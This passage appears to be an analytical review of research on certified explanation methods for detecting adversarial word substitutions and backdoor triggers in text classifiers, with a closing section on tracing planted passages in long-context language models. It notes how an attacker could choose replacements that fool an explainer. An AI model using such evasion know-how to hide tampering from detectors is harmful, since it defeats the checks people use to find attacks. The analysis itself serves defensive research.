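| Synonyms | AG News | 0.529 | 0.523 | 0.262 |

The vote-based score beat Shapley values by a large margin only on IMDb reviews with a backdoor. Shapley values did slightly better on SST-2 when the attacker used synonyms, and the two were nearly equal on AG News. The synonym attack, TextFooler, may have made the task easier for Shapley values because it chose which words to replace by testing the base model, the same model that the Shapley explainer examined. The attack therefore tended to change words that the explainer would rank highly anyway.

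LIME did only slightly better than guessing. Ten random words from a 24-word text would include 42% of the triggers on average, and LIME's lists on SST-2 included 49.8%. Another baseline used a language model to identify the important words from a list of masked texts and their labels. Its recall in the same test was only 16.5%, far below chance. These weak results may be due as much to how Wang and Jia set up the baselines as to limits of the methods.

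The synonym attack on IMDb was the hardest case for every method, partly because a list of ten words can't include all of the 14 or so that the attacker replaced. But only about a third of the words on the vote-based score's lists were ones the attacker had replaced.

Deleting the top 10% of words from these same reviews changed 98% of the labels. A label could change back while much of the tampering remained in the text, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the deletion had removed all of it. Deleting enough unaltered words that support the wrong label can also reverse a vote.

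The opposite happened on SST-2 with a backdoor. The vote-based score's top-10 lists included every trigger, but deleting the top 10% of words changed only 40% of the labels. One likely reason is that many of the sentences already had the label the attacker wanted, so removing the triggers would leave their labels unchanged.

Wang and Jia also tested filters for harmful prompts. The vote-based score usually found the harmful request somewhat better than the other methods, though LIME did slightly better in a few cases.

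### Why did Shapley values and LIME do worse?

Shapley values and LIME may have done worse because they explained the base model, or because their limit of 1,000 queries left too much sampling error. The experiments don't separate these causes directly, but several results suggest that sampling error was the main cause on long reviews.

When Wang and Jia deleted 20% of the words from unaltered IMDb reviews instead of 10%, the proportion of changed labels rose from 60% to 74.5% for the vote-based score, but only from 30% to 33% for Shapley values. The second tenth of the Shapley ranking apparently contained little useful information, as one would expect if the explainer could make only about five passes over each review. On SST-2, where the same budget allows about 47 passes, the proportion for Shapley values rose from 32% to 53%.

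A further test on unaltered texts included five more explainers, all of which explained the base model. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed for three of these explainers and the vote-based score:

| Explainer | SST-2, 10% deleted | SST-2, 20% deleted | IMDb, 10% deleted | IMDb, 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-based score | 32 | 68 | 60 | 70 |
| ContextCite | 30 | 68 | 56 | 60 |
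| Beta-Shapley | 28 | 62 | 34 | 42 |
| Kernel SHAP | 28 | 66 | 18 | 28 |

ContextCite fits a sparse linear model to the outputs for random subsets of the text. At the lower deletion rate, it changed 56% of the IMDb labels without using the ensemble's votes, nearly as many as the vote-based score changed. Explaining the wrong model therefore can't account for most of the difference between Shapley values (30%) and the vote-based score (60%) in the main test.

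Every result in this further test is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test used only 50 texts per data set. If so, the vote-based score beat ContextCite by two reviews at the lower deletion rate and five at the higher one.

Like ContextCite, LIME fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered texts, but it changed only 6% of the IMDb labels in the main test. This may be because LIME gives the most weight to variants close to the full text, and masking a few words of a long review will rarely change the base model's label. If so, LIME could do much better on these reviews with different settings.

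The vote-based score also gets better results from far fewer queries. In the earlier test with 200 groups per text, deleting 20% of the words changed the labels of 99% of attacked IMDb reviews, compared with 84% for Shapley values with 1,000 queries.

In the experiments, the vote-based score does better than rough estimates of the base model's Shapley value. This does not mean that it beats Shapley values in general, because it gives the same ranking as the exact redrawn Shapley value, which is a different quantity from the base model's. The experiments do not include Shapley values of the ensemble under the masked value function.

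### The attackers were not trying to hide

Neither attack took the explanation into account. TextFooler stops when the label changes, and the backdoor always uses the same trigger. Against these attacks, Shapley values often worked well, with a top-10 recall for triggers of 0.987 on SST-2 and 0.936 on AG News. They missed many of the triggers on IMDb, but ordinary sampling error alone can explain those misses, so they aren't evidence that anyone deceived the explainer.

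An attacker trying to deceive an explainer would look for replacement words that change the label and also get low scores, and would have to repeat the search for each explainer. Zhang and colleagues' image attacks show how much targeting the explainer can matter. Wang and Jia ran no such attack against Shapley values, LIME or their own score. The evidence that their score resists such an attack comes from the theorem, which needs the corrections described earlier.

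Many of the changes would also have been obvious to a human reader. In one AG News item, the attack turned "The Chicago Board Options Exchange said Tuesday" into "The boodle gameboard alternative Exchange aforesaid Tues". An analyst could find these words without an explainer, and could spot the backdoor's repeated "cf" almost as easily. The tests are still reasonable for comparing rankings, but an explainer would be most useful when the altered text reads naturally. An attacker who had to keep the text natural would have fewer replacements to choose from and might change different words.

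### What the certified rates mean

Wang and Jia also calculated certified detection rates. For each input they divided the certified detection size by T, the number of features the attacker may change, and then averaged the results. For images, the rates were:

| Data set | Labels | Accuracy | 1 changed patch | 3 changed patches | 5 changed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
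| ImageNette | 10 | 94% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The features are square patches, 256 per image at the stated patch size. The ensemble keeps 5% of them in each group, and the explanation lists the top 5%, or about 13 patches. Wang and Jia also mention 1,024 features for CIFAR-10, so the setting for that data set is unclear. They interpret the 0.84 for ImageNette as a guarantee of detecting 84% of the manipulated patches when an attacker changes five.

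The rates do not support this interpretation. Like AG News, all three data sets have more than two labels, so the published condition doesn't guarantee detection.

The averages also include images that no attacker could have made the ensemble mislabel. With 13 of 256 patches in each group, five changed patches affect about 23% of the groups. Even if all these groups switched from the original label to the runner-up, the gap between the two labels would shrink by only 46 percentage points. An image with a larger gap is safe from any five-patch attack, but the formula will usually count it as a case of full detection.

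Suppose 80% of the images are safe in this way, and for each of the other 20% the theorem certifies only one of the five changed patches. The average would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, the same as the rate for ImageNette. The true mix could be much better, but Wang and Jia don't report how many images were safe. An average over only the images that an attacker might defeat would be more useful.

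In Wang and Jia's experiments on texts, the certified rates rise when the explanation lists more words and fall when the attacker may change more words. Drawing more groups and masking more words both raise the rates considerably, while the confidence level makes little difference. In a two-label simulation, a larger gap between the vote shares also raises the certified rate. For a fixed masking rate, shorter inputs have higher certified rates because the confidence intervals cover fewer features.

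The charts that vary these settings cover one to three changed words. The average number of words TextFooler replaced is within that range on SST-2 (2.47) but far above it on AG News (10.98) and IMDb (14.31).

The theorem could not certify detection of such large attacks even in the best case. Suppose every group originally votes for the correct label. To certify that even one changed word appears in a short list, the main condition requires

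d / (2kT) ≥ P(a group contains a changed word, given that it contains a particular unchanged word)

For a 200-word review with 40 words per group, the left side is 2.5/T. Here is how the two sides compare:

| Changed words (T) | Left side | Right side | Certified in a short list? | Can an attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.482 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.585 | Yes | Possibly |
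| 5 | 0.500 | 0.668 | No | Possibly |

With three changes, an attacker can affect only 49% of the groups, which is not enough to overturn a unanimous vote. With five or more, the theorem gives a guarantee only if the list includes nearly the whole review. Four is therefore the only number of changes at which an attack might work and a short list still has a guarantee. The theorem's condition is harder to meet when the original vote is less confident. The upper limit is also four changed words for a 21-word sentence with four words per group.

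The prediction certificates that Zeng and colleagues estimated cover similarly small attacks, with a median of two words on SST-2 and five on AG News. TextFooler's averages may overstate how many changes an attacker needs, because it may replace words that hardly matter to the ensemble. A better attack might need to change far fewer than 14 words on IMDb.

### Tracing text in long documents

Researchers face a similar problem with language models that read long documents before answering. If an answer is wrong or harmful, an investigator may want to know which passage caused it, especially if someone could have planted the passage. *TracLLM* (2025), which Wang and Jia wrote with Wei Zou and Runpeng Geng, describes a method for tracing an output back to the passages that caused it.

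*TracLLM* reports that existing attribution methods such as Shapley values are inaccurate for this task, slow to compute, or both. It builds on these methods instead of replacing them. It uses a guided search to reduce computation, and combines and denoises the scores to make them more accurate. This fits the IMDb evidence that much of the trouble with Shapley values on long texts comes from using too few queries, and that better sampling or search may fix part of it.

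This is only indirect evidence about random subspace classifiers, because the task is to explain one language model's output instead of a vote. Finding a passage that led to an answer also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't hide such a passage. The two papers share authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

No independent team seems to have repeated the EnsembleSHAP experiments. Wang and Jia have published their code, so others could fairly easily test the result on long reviews by giving the Shapley explainer more queries and also running it on the ensemble. If more queries to the base model nearly closed the gap on IMDb, sampling error would be the main cause. If the gap remained, the difference between the base model and the ensemble would matter more than the ContextCite results suggest.
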